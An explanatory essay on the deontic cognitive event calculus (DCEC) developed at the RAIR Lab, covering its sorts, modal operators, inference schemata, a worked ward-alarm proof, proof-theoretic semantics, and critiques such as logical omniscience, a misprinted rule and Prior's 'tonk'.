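# The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus and Its Automated Provers

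## What problem was the calculus built to solve?

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal logic for reasoning about what agents perceive, know, believe, intend and ought to do as events unfold. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their collaborators developed it, mainly at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. "Deontic" means having to do with duty, "cognitive" refers to the mental states, and the event calculus is an older theory of change over time that DCEC contains. Several programs search for proofs in the logic, chiefly ShadowProver. Researchers have used DCEC to model moral principles and people's reasoning about other people's beliefs, and have demonstrated it on small humanoid robots.

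The motive came from robot ethics. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) asked how people could know in advance that a robot in a hospital or on a battlefield would behave ethically. They proposed letting robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". They used "deontic logic" to mean a logic that formalizes an ethical code.

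Human overseers choose the ethical code, and Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference between utilitarian, Kantian or other candidates. Logicians translate the code into formulas, then add general background, such as the ordering of moments in time, and local facts, such as the floor plan of the hospital. For every meaningful action there must be a proof from these formulas that the action is at least permissible. If the software cannot settle the matter, the robot stops and people work out the answer with an interactive proof tool. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test so far and still fail the next one. This is an advantage, but a proof is reliable only if its premises are true, and a robot with the wrong floor plan can have a valid proof that it should take a wrong action.

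Bringsjord and colleagues considered a case with two robots on a night shift in an intensive care unit. One patient depends on life support and the other needs an expensive painkiller. The robots could wrongly switch off the first patient's life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, or delay the second patient's painkiller to save money. The researchers wrote down four candidate codes and tested whether the best outcome, in which the life support stays on and the painkiller arrives, provably follows from each. It follows only from the code that forbids both actions. The proof also needs the premise that the robots always carry out their most stringent obligations. The logic therefore shows what obedient robots would do under a given code, but engineers have to ensure that the robots obey.

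### Formulas, proofs and searches that never end

A formula is a sentence in a notation strict enough for a machine to process. Loves(mary, tom) is a formula, made of a relation symbol and two names. Connectives for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" build larger formulas out of smaller ones. Quantifiers make formulas general: ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is at least one". So the formula

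∀x ∀y (Loves(x, y) → Loves(y, x))

means that all love is returned. First-order logic is the standard language with names, relations and quantifiers over things.

A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Bringsjord and colleagues prove that Tom loves Mary from the premises that Mary loves Tom and that all love is returned (if x loves y, then y loves x). Substituting Mary for x and Tom for y in the second premise gives "if Mary loves Tom, then Tom loves Mary". Modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q", then gives Loves(tom, mary). (The published version puts these steps inside a proof by contradiction, which is not needed.) A machine can check each line by the form of the formulas alone, without using the meaning of "loves".

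Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. A program can generate all possible proofs from given premises in order of length, so if a first-order formula follows from them, the program will eventually find a proof. If the formula does not follow, the search may go on forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can avoid this for first-order logic in general. Logicians therefore call first-order provability semi-decidable. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) concede in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* that DCEC has the same limitation, since it contains first-order logic.

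A robot under the 2006 rule does not act without a proof, but waiting for one can break a second requirement, that robots perform the actions that are obligatory for them, ties and conflicts aside. A robot that is still searching for permission to restart a ventilator breaks this requirement. Bringsjord and colleagues, who set both requirements, propose to settle negative cases by finding a counter-model, a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. This works well when a small counter-model exists, but some formulas have no small counter-model.

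### Duty

Nothing so far expresses an obligation. Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, adds one symbol to the logic of whole sentences: ○P means that it ought to be the case that P. Its axioms include every tautology, that is, every sentence whose connectives alone guarantee its truth. The axiom ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q) means that if P → Q and P are both obligatory, so is Q. The axiom ○P → ¬○¬P means that P and its negation cannot both be obligatory. The system has two rules, modus ponens and a rule that derives ○P from P when P has a proof, so something does not become a duty merely by happening. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that ordinary stories of neglected duty lead to a contradiction in this system.

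Standard deontic logic also has no way to represent an agent. "It ought to be that the patient gets the painkiller" does not oblige either robot to deliver it. For the hospital case, Bringsjord and colleagues turned to a logic by John Horty, in which one can write that a particular agent ought to see to it that P. Murakami had axiomatized that logic and proved it decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is a theorem. But its expressive power is limited. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids robots to harm humans, requires a richer logic, with quantifiers over robots, humans and states of affairs.

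The logic must also represent mental states, because many moral principles depend on what an agent believed and intended at the moment of acting. An intention the agent gave up a week before does not count. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists what a logic for such principles must have: operators for several mental states as well as for obligation, a time attached to each of them, a way for agents to have beliefs about themselves as themselves, and quantifiers. The list was published long after the first version of the calculus, so it is as much a justification in hindsight as a specification, but it fairly describes what standard deontic logic lacks.

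### A lamp that stays on

A robot has to work out how its actions will change the world. DCEC takes its account of change from the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. In the introductory version that Shanahan presents in *The Event Calculus Explained*, the user supplies what happens when and what actions do, and the logic yields what is true when. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "the lamp is lit".

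Suppose someone switches a lamp on at time 1 and off at time 6. Four formulas describe the case:

- Initiates(switchOn, lit, t)
- Terminates(switchOff, lit, t)
- Happens(switchOn, 1)
- Happens(switchOff, 6)

The central axiom, in Shanahan's notation, is

HoldsAt(f, t2) ← Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2)

where Clipped(t1, f, t2) means that some event between t1 and t2 terminated f. In words, a fluent holds if an earlier event started it and nothing has stopped it since. Is the lamp lit at time 4? Switching on at time 1 started the fluent, 1 is earlier than 4, and no terminating event falls between them, so it is. At time 7 the switching-off falls in the interval, and the axiom no longer gives that result. At time 6 exactly the lamp still counts as lit, because in this version a fluent holds at the moment of the event that ends it.

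Nobody had to write down that the lamp was lit at times 2, 3 and 4, because conditions persist until something ends them. Researchers call this the commonsense law of inertia. But the "nothing has stopped it" step does not strictly follow from the four formulas, which don't exclude an unlisted event at time 3 or a world in which sneezing puts out lamps. This is the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what actions change without also listing everything they leave alone. Shanahan's solution is to assume that the listed events are the only events and the listed effects the only effects. Conclusions then become provisional. If it turns out that someone cut the power at time 3, and that this puts out the lamp, the conclusion that the lamp is lit at time 4 must be withdrawn.

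Researchers are still extending this core, for example to fluents with numerical values, such as counters (*Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*, 2026). For DCEC, *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* (Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, 2015) places the axioms inside an operator for common knowledge, so every agent in the model knows how events work, knows that the others know it, and so on. One agent can then work out what another will expect to happen.

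### The killer, the knife and Moe

The event calculus on its own has no room for minds. The obvious way to make room is to treat knowing as one more relation, K, between an agent and a fact, and to let first-order logic do the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show where that leads with a five-line proof about an agent a who is thinking about a killing:

1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). Premise: a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
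2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). Premise: a does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Premise: Moe is in fact the owner of the knife.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)). From lines 1 and 3.
5. Contradiction, from lines 2 and 4.

The three premises can easily be true together. A detective may be sure that whoever owns the knife did it and have no idea whose knife it is. The trouble enters at line 4, where the proof replaces "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" because the two names pick out the same man. First-order logic allows this replacement everywhere, and usually it is right to: if the owner of the knife is tall, then Moe is tall. Logicians call a context extensional when such swaps never change the truth of a sentence. Knowledge creates an intensional context, in which they can. (The word has an s. Intention, with a t, is only one of the mental states that behave this way.)

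In classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, so a robot with these three premises could prove any action permissible, including actions unrelated to the murder case, such as switching off life support. That would undermine a programme that relies on proof for its safety.

On its page about the calculus, the RAIR Lab also considers encoding belief as a fluent, belief(a, f), instead of a relation. It finds the same unwanted swap and adds that more complex encodings in first-order logic "all seem to fail". This claim is stronger than what the lab's members write elsewhere. Govindarajulu and colleagues agree that turning mental operators into plain predicates leads to inconsistency, but they also describe a method that writes out the whole proof system of the richer logic inside first-order logic. They call this method accurate, though it can be inefficient. Bringsjord and colleagues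 had recommended a simple encoding of this kind to readers who wanted to check the hospital example. The knife example therefore rules out the naive encoding but not the encoding of the whole proof system, where the objection is speed.

DCEC makes knowledge a modal operator, a symbol that attaches to a whole statement. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ, where φ can be any formula, including one about what somebody else knows. Similar operators cover belief, desire, intention and perception, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives "Galileo believes that the earth moves" as a typical report of such an attitude. The fact that Moe owns the knife no longer justifies a substitution inside K, so line 4 does not follow. If a comes to know that Moe owns the knife, a can reach the conclusion by reasoning.

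Modal operators usually get their meaning from possible-worlds semantics, in which "a believes P" is true when P holds in every world compatible with a's beliefs. DCEC's designers reject this approach and define the operators by their rules of inference.

### From one model to a family

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord published separate implementations of a logic of knowledge for several agents and of the deontic logic behind the hospital case. The event calculus entered this work through a question from psychology about whether a subject can attribute to someone else a belief that the subject knows to be false. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks*, date the first robust simulation of this false-belief test in formal logic to about 2007. Wahl and Spada had already published a computational model of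 the test in 2000, but it did not use a logic. Arkoudas and Bringsjord's 2008 paper on the logic-based simulation introduced the cognitive event calculi, which combine the event calculus with operators for mental states.

The deontic version added obligation, and the RAIR Lab lists a formal specification for it from 2013. DCEC* adds beliefs about oneself, and its star is a tribute to the notation of the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. Bello and colleagues explain the need for such beliefs with a story by John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess, until he realizes that he is that shopper. The puzzle resembles the knife example, with oneself in Moe's place. Perry had a true belief about the man with the torn bag but lacked the belief that would make him stop, "I am making a mess".

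The lab now treats DCEC as one member of an open-ended family of cognitive calculi. According to the RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi*, one builds such a calculus by taking an ordinary logical system, adding modal operators for mental verbs, removing the separate semantics, and adding rules of inference for the new operators. Anyone can extend the result by adding an operator and its rules, and the lab has often done so. A 2014 paper, reproduced in part in Bringsjord and Giancola's *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (2019), already includes an extension for counterfactual statements. Bello and colleagues mention several dialects of DCEC*, and versions within the dialects, with version numbers still to come, so two papers that use "DCEC" may have different operators and rules.

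## What can be said in the calculus, and what follows from what?

DCEC has several dialects, so a precise account has to start with one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the language and rules in an appendix to their 2017 paper on the doctrine of double effect, and later papers from the lab refer readers there for the full system. The other dialects are easiest to understand as departures from this version.

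### Sorts

DCEC is a sorted logic. Every name and variable belongs to a declared sort, much as a variable in a typed programming language has a type, and each relation accepts only arguments of the right sorts. Six sorts do most of the work:

- Agent: a human or a machine that can act.
- Moment: a point in time. It can have a plain name, such as t1, or a complex one, such as birthday(son(jack)).
- Event: something that happens at a moment.
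- ActionType: an act in the abstract, such as eating, with no eater and no time.
- Action: an event that consists in an agent's doing something.
- Fluent: a condition in the event calculus's sense, such as "the alarm is sounding".

The function *action* takes an agent and an action type and returns an action, so action(jack, running) is the event of Jack's running. The formula happens(action(jack, running), 3) means that Jack runs at moment 3. Some events, such as power cuts, have no agent, but every action is an event, so the event calculus can cover what agents do without new axioms. DCEC keeps the event calculus's relations with small changes of spelling, so Shanahan's HoldsAt becomes holds(f, t). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their approach would also work with other theories of change, such as the situation calculus.

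### Operators

This table lists the operators, with examples from an invented hospital ward with a robot r, a nurse n and a patient p.

| Operator | Example | In English |
|---|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ), perception | P(r, 1, holds(sounding, 1)) | At moment 1 the robot perceives that the alarm is sounding. |
| K(a, t, φ), knowledge | K(n, 2, happens(action(r, leave), 1)) | At moment 2 the nurse knows that the robot left at moment 1. |
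| B(a, t, φ), belief | B(n, 2, K(r, 2, holds(sounding, 2))) | At moment 2 the nurse believes that the robot knows that the alarm is sounding. |
| C(t, φ), common knowledge | C(1, holds(nightShift, 1)) | At moment 1 it is common knowledge that the night shift is under way. |
| S(a, b, t, φ), communication | S(n, r, 3, holds(empty, 3)) | At moment 3 the nurse tells the robot that the bed is empty. |
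| D(a, t, holds(f, t′)), desire | D(p, 3, holds(quiet, 4)) | At moment 3 the patient wants it to be quiet at moment 4. |
| I(a, t, φ), intention | I(r, 1, happens(action(r, respond), 2)) | At moment 1 the robot intends to respond at moment 2. |
| O(a, t, φ, χ), obligation | O(r, 1, holds(sounding, 1), happens(action(r, respond), 2)) | At moment 1, given that the alarm is sounding, the robot ought to respond at moment 2. |

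S also has a form with no hearer, S(a, t, φ), for public announcements. Operators can nest to any depth, as in the nurse's belief about the robot's knowledge.

The obligation operator takes four arguments, but logicians call it dyadic because two of them are statements, a condition and a content. The operator in standard deontic logic takes only the content. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that adding the condition blocks that logic's well-known contradictions. A prohibition is an obligation whose content is negated.

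The printed grammar describes the core of the language, and the papers go beyond it when an example requires more. The grammar allows only a fluent as the object of a desire, so a formula cannot directly state that the patient wants the nurse to know something. It also allows only an action, or the absence of one, as the content of an obligation. Yet in the same paper's trolley example, the agent ought to bring about a state of affairs in which two people do not die.

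The 2017 version has quantifiers over agents, moments and other objects, but not over formulas. For example, one can write that every robot knows that the alarm is sounding, but not that the robot knows everything the nurse knows.

### Rules

DCEC uses natural deduction, a style of proof that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, for "and", "or", "not", "if" and the quantifiers. Each symbol has rules for bringing it into a proof and rules for taking it out. For example, one can infer "P and Q" from P and Q, and P from "P and Q". The mental operators and obligation have their own inference schemata, which also give them their meaning.

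In the schemata, Γ is a set of formulas, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ is provable from Γ.

- **R_K**: from K(a, t1, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t1 ≤ t2, infer K(a, t2, φ).
- **R_B**: from B(a, t1, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ and t1 ≤ t2, infer B(a, t2, φ).
- **R1**: with no premises, infer C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)).
- **R2**: with no premises, infer C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)).
- **R3**: from C(t, φ) and t ≤ t1, …, t ≤ tn, infer K(a1, t1, … K(an, tn, φ) …).
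- **R4**: from K(a, t, φ), infer φ.
- **R12**: from S(s, h, t, φ), infer B(h, t, B(s, t, φ)).
- **R13**: from I(a, t, happens(action(a\*, α), t′)), infer P(a, t, happens(action(a\*, α), t)).
- **R14**: from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)).

Under R_K and R_B, agents know whatever follows from what they know and believe whatever follows from what they believe, from the moment they hold the premises. R1 and R2 make it common knowledge that perceiving something brings knowledge of it and that knowledge brings belief. R3 lets us derive chains of knowledge of any length from common knowledge, such as "the nurse knows that the robot knows that the nurse knows". Under R4, whatever an agent knows is true. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which uses DCEC to describe a room, needs mainly these six rules and leaves out intention and duty.

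Under R12, a hearer who is told something comes to believe that the speaker believes it, but the rule doesn't make the hearer believe it too. If the nurse tells the robot that bed 4 is empty, the robot will act as if the bed were empty only if the modeller adds a premise that the robot trusts the nurse. R12 also treats every speaker as sincere, so if the robot already believes that the nurse thinks the bed is occupied, it ends up with contradictory beliefs about the nurse, where a person would suspect a lie.

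The rules missing from the list are routine. R5 to R7 make it common knowledge that agents can apply modus ponens to what they know, believe or share as common knowledge, and R8 to R10 make a few laws of logic common knowledge. R10 should let agents turn "if P and Q, then R" into "if P, then if Q, then R", but both the 2017 appendix and the slides of Bringsjord and Giancola print ψ in place of the final R. Taken literally, that version makes every statement provable: if P and R are the same logical truth and Q is dropped, ψ can be any statement, even a false one. This is surely a typo, but it has been copied from paper to paper, and anyone who implements the calculus from the published rules has to correct it.

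### An alarm at night

A short proof about an invented case shows how the schemata are used. A ward robot, r, hears an alarm at moment 1, and it has a duty to respond at moment 2 if the alarm is sounding. Let φ stand for holds(sounding, 1) and χ for happens(action(r, respond), 2).

1. P(r, 1, φ). Premise: the robot perceives that the alarm is sounding.
2. O(r, 1, φ, χ). Premise: given the alarm, the robot ought to respond.
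3. B(r, 1, O(r, 1, φ, χ)). Premise: the robot believes that it has this duty.
4. P(r, 1, φ) → K(r, 1, φ). From R1, R3 and R4.
5. K(r, 1, φ). From lines 1 and 4, by modus ponens.
6. K(r, 1, φ) → B(r, 1, φ). From R2, R3 and R4.
7. B(r, 1, φ). From lines 5 and 6, by modus ponens.
8. K(r, 1, I(r, 1, χ)). From lines 7, 3 and 2, by R14.
9. I(r, 1, χ). From line 8, by R4.

Line 4 takes three steps. R1 makes the conditional common knowledge, R3 derives that the robot knows it, and R4 removes the knowledge operator, leaving the conditional. Line 6 works the same way. Line 8, the moral step, turns a duty into an intention.

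Applying R4 to line 5 gives φ, so perception in DCEC is never mistaken. If the robot's microphone picks up an alarm on a patient's television, line 1 is false, and the modeller has to add the mistaken belief in line 7 as a premise. The rest of the proof still holds, because R14 requires only that the robot believe the condition. A false alarm therefore produces the same intention as a real one, which seems right for a robot that responds to alarms.

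R14 is stricter about the duty, which must exist as well as be believed in. A hacker who convinces the robot that it ought to unlock the drug cabinet has supplied line 3 but not line 2, so no intention follows by this rule. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues left this safeguard out of a smaller calculus that has operators only for belief, obligation and goals. In that calculus, an agent acquires the goal if it believes that it has a duty under some condition and that the condition holds, whether or not the duty is real. This is closer to the position of an actual robot, which has only its own beliefs to go on. The safeguard in R14 depends on how well the engineers control which obligations enter the premises.

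Published examples follow the same pattern. In the 2017 trolley model, an agent knows its situation, has a duty to save two people and believes it has that duty, and it comes to intend that they not die. *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2018) describes software agents that enlist one another's help over a network. One agent, in a car, has a contract that obliges it to check the weather whenever something unusual is going on. It believes from the start that a crowded store is unusual, and later perceives that the store is crowded.

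The car agent's proof needs one step that the alarm example did not. The agent has to carry its earlier belief about crowded stores forward to the later moment and combine it with what it now sees, and R_B does both. The agent then believes that something unusual is happening, and R14 gives it the intention to check the weather. Once it learns of a storm, a second duty requires it to tell an agent in the house, which has a duty to see that the family has supplies. By R12, the message leads the house agent to believe only that the car agent believes there is a storm. Only some of the formulas are published, and a complete model would need another that lets the house agent infer the storm from the report.

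### Oneself

DCEC\* differs from the 2017 version mainly in how it refers to the agent itself. It has a sort called Self and a function \* that maps an agent to that agent as seen from the inside. If r is the robot, r\* is what the robot would call "I". The 2017 appendix still uses a\* in several places but declares neither the sort nor the function, so the star is formally undefined there.

Both versions of R14 conclude that the agent knows its intention, although the 2017 commentary speaks only of obligations becoming intentions. The DCEC\* rule, in the form that Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce, is:

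from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a\*, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))) and O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a\*, α), t′)), infer K(a, t, I(a\*, t, happens(action(a\*, α), t′))).

Suppose the ward has ten identical robots and a roster on which unit 7 must answer alarms. Unit 7 has read the roster but does not know that it is unit 7. It believes that unit 7 ought to respond. The 2017 rule requires no other belief about duty, so an intention follows, though the robot would have no reason to act on it. The starred rule requires the belief "I ought to respond", which this robot lacks, so no intention follows. Like the supermarket shopper, the robot does not realize that its belief is about itself, and the extra notation is useful here because it distinguishes the two beliefs.

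DCEC\* is also narrower in that its grammar lets agents intend only their own actions. The 2017 version allows any formula after I, which the trolley model needs because it makes the survival of two people the object of an intention. Rule R15 of DCEC\* lets one replace the condition of an obligation with an equivalent one, but it does not specify how strong the equivalence must be. If it is enough for both conditions to be true, then when the alarm sounds on a Tuesday, a duty that depends on the alarm also depends on its being Tuesday. The intended relation is presumably provable equivalence.

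### From intention to deed

R13 is the least settled of the schemata. An agent that intends at noon to take the five o'clock bus should presumably perceive itself taking the bus at five. The 2017 appendix gives the perception and the bus ride the same time as the intention, so the agent perceives itself taking the bus at noon. Bringsjord and colleagues corrected the timing in 2018, so that P(a, t′, ψ) follows from t < t′ and I(a, t, ψ). They also acknowledge that the rule leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions, and *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) repeats the caveat.

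That is a large omission for a logic of ethics. Agents know what they perceive, and what they know is true, so with the corrected R13 the alarm proof needs only a few more lines to conclude that the robot does respond. Any agent that has a duty, believes it has that duty and believes that the duty's condition holds will fulfil it. The hospital study of 2006 needed an explicit premise that the robots obey their obligations, which readers could see and question. In DCEC, the rules contain much of that assumption, and readers are less likely to notice it there.

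Conflicting obligations cause a worse problem. Suppose a robot ought to enter a room and also ought not to enter it, and believes both. R14 then yields an intention to enter and an intention not to enter, and the 2018 form of R13 makes both succeed, so the robot enters the room and does not enter it. Anything can be proved from this contradiction. The obligation operator alone does not produce it, because that operator has hardly any rules.

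Bringsjord and colleagues come close to such a case in the same paper. A household agent detects carbon monoxide while a family sleeps, and every way of waking them would breach a contract. The agent turns the bedroom television up to full volume, because the moral duty to save the family overrides the legal prohibitions. To represent this, they use a dialect with separate operators for legal and moral obligation. They give no rule for how one overrides the other, although the agent's decision depends on it.

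### Knowing every consequence

R_K has an implausible consequence. The first-order part of DCEC is strong enough to state the axioms of arithmetic, and by R_K an agent that knows them knows, at the same moment, everything they imply, including theorems that no one has yet proved. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls this consequence absurd and asks how we could ever learn anything from deduction if we already knew everything that follows from what we know. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience. Possible-worlds semantics has it too. The designers of DCEC could have avoided the problem by rejecting that semantics, but they reintroduced it by adopting R_K and R_B.

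R_K is dangerous in a robot that works among people because the robot can attribute knowledge to them that they lack. A nurse may know that a patient takes two drugs, and know from a course years ago that the combination is dangerous, without ever having put the two facts together. R_K implies that the nurse knows the patient is in danger, so a robot that reasons with this rule has no reason to warn the nurse. The nurse missed only a one-step inference, so the objection does not depend on advanced mathematics.

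The robot's beliefs about itself raise a separate problem with time. In the calculus, the robot believes a consequence as soon as it believes the premises, but the program that searches for the proof may need an hour or may never finish. A formula that dates a belief to moment 1 therefore doesn't show when the robot will be able to act on it.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that ordinary humans do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs. They defend the two rules as a model of idealized agents, and suggest that the model comes closer to how deliberate agents such as organizations reason. The 2018 paper adds nations as an example. The defence is fair for some uses. When two governments with large staffs spend months planning against each other, it is prudent for each to assume that the other will see the implications of what it knows. The defence is weaker for hospitals, where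 the robot must model people who are tired and in a hurry. Even among large organizations, few have worked out everything their own records imply.

They also mention that some dialects limit how deeply operators may be nested. This keeps an agent from reasoning endlessly about what others know of its knowledge, and it may well make proofs easier to find. The limit doesn't help in the nurse's case, which involves no nesting.

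A better reply, and a common one among logicians, is to read B as implicit belief, meaning whatever follows from what an agent holds, noticed or not. The closure rules are then harmless, but R14 becomes odd. It would give an agent intentions, and knowledge of those intentions, based on beliefs it has never noticed, and such intentions do not make a robot act.

Braüner (2014), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks*, observes that Arkoudas and Bringsjord tailored the axioms and rules of the earliest version of the calculus (2008) to avoid logical omniscience. DCEC\* keeps something of that design, since it has no schema that turns an arbitrary proof into a belief. Its agents reason in single steps, and one rule, R11a, lets an agent that believes both φ and φ → ψ believe ψ as well. Bringsjord and Giancola's slides contain two versions of R11a, and one requires only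 that φ → ψ be true, not that the agent believe it. A conditional is true whenever its consequent is, so on a literal reading of that version, an agent with any belief at all would believe every truth.

Stepwise rules also have a drawback. If the designers leave out a step that people take without effort, the modelled agents cannot take it until someone notices the gap and adds a rule. R_K and R_B make this work unnecessary, which probably explains why the 2017 version adopted them.

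R_B also prevents agents from ever giving up a belief, because its conclusion holds at every later moment, and the defence does not address this effect. If the robot believes at moment 1 that the alarm is a drill and learns at moment 5 that it was not, then at moment 5 it believes both and, by the same rule, everything else. A realistic agent needs some way to change its mind, and later members of the family let it do so by grading beliefs according to strength.

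## What do the operators mean if there are no possible worlds?

The schemata determine which steps are allowed in a proof, but they don't obviously explain what "believes" means. Most logicians explain that separately, using possible worlds. Suppose a nurse is certain that the alarm is sounding but has no idea whether the patient in bed 4 is awake. The alarm is sounding in every situation compatible with the nurse's beliefs, so the nurse believes that it is sounding. The patient is awake in some of those situations and asleep in others, so the nurse has no belief either way about whether the patient is awake.

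Saul Kripke gave this idea its standard form around 1960. A Kripke model has a set of worlds, a relation between them, and a record of which simple sentences are true at each world. "The nurse believes φ" is true at a world if φ is true at every world the relation links it to. Logicians get different logics by placing conditions on the relation. For example, if the relation links every world to itself, φ is true wherever the operator applied to φ is true, which suits knowledge but not belief.

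In *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, a 2019 workshop talk in Delhi, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept possible worlds for necessity and possibility but reject them for mental states as cognitively unrealistic. Nobody surveys every situation compatible with their beliefs, but a theory of meaning need not describe what goes on in people's heads. The more serious objection is logical omniscience, which R_B also brings into DCEC. Worlds can also leave a statement open, as in the logic of conjecture in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), where they represent coherent states of mind.

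Their other objection is that knowledge requires a justification, which is hard to represent with worlds. If one nurse knows of an allergy from the patient's chart and another from having seen the reaction, the simplest possible-worlds models treat their knowledge alike. DCEC does too, because the formula K(n, 2, φ) has no place for a reason, and a modeller can add the formula as a premise without giving one. Sergei Artemov's justification logic includes the reason in the formula, and Melvin Fitting gave that logic a possible-worlds semantics in 2005.

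The talk also contains a more general argument. To show that (p ∧ q) ↔ (q ∧ p) is true whatever p and q are, one uses a clause such as "φ → ψ is true if and only if, if φ is true, then ψ is true". The clause contains an "if", so anyone who applies it must already be able to reason with "if", and that ability does not come from truth values. On this view, inference is more basic than truth in a model. But the argument also applies to ordinary truth tables, which the same two researchers kept for the first-order part of DCEC in 2017, and to their own definitions, which a reader also needs "if" to follow.

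### Meaning from rules

The alternative goes back to Gentzen, who suggested that the introduction rules of natural deduction, which bring a symbol into a proof, act as its definition. The elimination rules, which take the symbol out again, only draw out what that definition contains. The rules for "and" do not mention truth. The introduction rule gives the grounds for asserting P ∧ Q, namely P and Q, and the elimination rules give its consequences, which are also P and Q. Because the grounds and consequences match, one can replace a proof that introduces P ∧ Q and then immediately eliminates it to get P with the proof of P that the introduction already required.

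Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz built a theory of valid proof on this observation. According to *Base-extension Semantics for Modal Logic* (Eckhardt and Pym, 2024), a proof is valid in this theory if certain fixed operations can turn it into a canonical proof, one without unnecessary detours. Logicians call the general approach proof-theoretic semantics. Nissim Francez and Roy Dyckhoff, whom the designers of DCEC cite, applied it to a fragment of English in 2010. To infer "every nurse smiles", for example, one assumes that an arbitrary individual is a nurse and derives that this individual smiles. From "every nurse smiles" and "Mary is a nurse", one infers that Mary smiles. These rules replace Richard Montague's more usual account of "every", which uses sets of individuals in a model.

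Belief fits the pattern less neatly. In DCEC an agent can come to believe something because it knows it, because someone has told it something, or because the belief follows from its other beliefs. A belief can then lead to further beliefs and, when there is a duty, to an intention. This is a reasonable sketch of the role of belief in thought, but the grounds for belief are incomplete in a way that the grounds for "and" are not, since no schema produces a belief from a misperception.

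R_B also differs in kind from the rules for "and" because one of its premises, Γ ⊢ φ, is a statement that a proof exists. To apply the rule, a program has to search for a proof of φ from the agent's beliefs and then record φ as a new belief. This is why Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that "arbitrary computations over proofs" give the modal operators their meaning. The phrase covers much more than Gentzen's rules. For example, in the 2017 paper they define an operator for when one effect is a means to another by comparing what can be proved before and after deleting some of the premises.

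That paper combines two theories of meaning. Pure first-order formulas keep their standard semantics, in which "if" and "not" work on truth values, and only the modal operators get their meaning from proofs. Many DCEC formulas mix the two. R1, for example, makes it common knowledge that P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ), where an ordinary "if" connects two modal formulas. A truth-functional "if" needs a truth value on each side, but the proof-based account gives only the conditions for proving each modal formula. The lab's later statements avoid the mixture. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024) describes cognitive calculi as having no model theory.

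### The definition of a cognitive calculus

The RAIR Lab starts from a logical system, which it defines as a triple ⟨L, I, S⟩. L is a formal language, I is a set of inference schemata, and S is a formal semantics. Three steps turn such a system into a cognitive calculus:

1. Expand L with modal operators for mental verbs of the kind that textbooks of cognitive psychology cover. Also add expressions about provability, such as Φ ⊢ φ.
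2. Delete S, which for propositional logic means the truth tables. If desired, move parts of it into I, rewritten as inference schemata that use the new provability expressions.
3. Expand I with schemata for the new operators, such as one that derives Bφ from Kφ.

The first step is why the name includes "cognitive", and the second is why it includes "calculus". What remains is a language and its rules.

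The effect of the deletion in step 2 depends on the starting logic. For first-order logic, it doesn't change which formulas are provable or valid, because Kurt Gödel proved that the usual rules derive exactly the formulas that are true in every model. Second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, becomes weaker without its standard models, because no checkable set of rules derives exactly the formulas that are true in all of them. This matters because the 2024 paper includes unrestricted third-order logic in the family.

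### A connective that proves everything

The definition places no limit on the schemata that step 3 can add. In the 2017 appendix, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that an extension of DCEC is legitimate as long as the new construct has "appropriate inference schemata". They do not define "appropriate". Arthur Prior showed in 1960 why someone should. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

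- Introduction: from P, infer P tonk Q.
- Elimination: from P tonk Q, infer Q.

Suppose a ward robot accepts the rules for tonk and knows that the alarm is sounding. It can infer "the alarm is sounding tonk it is permissible to switch off the life support", and then, by tonk's elimination rule, that it is permissible to switch off the life support. It could reach any other conclusion the same way. Tonk has rules but no meaning, so rules alone are not enough to give a symbol a meaning.

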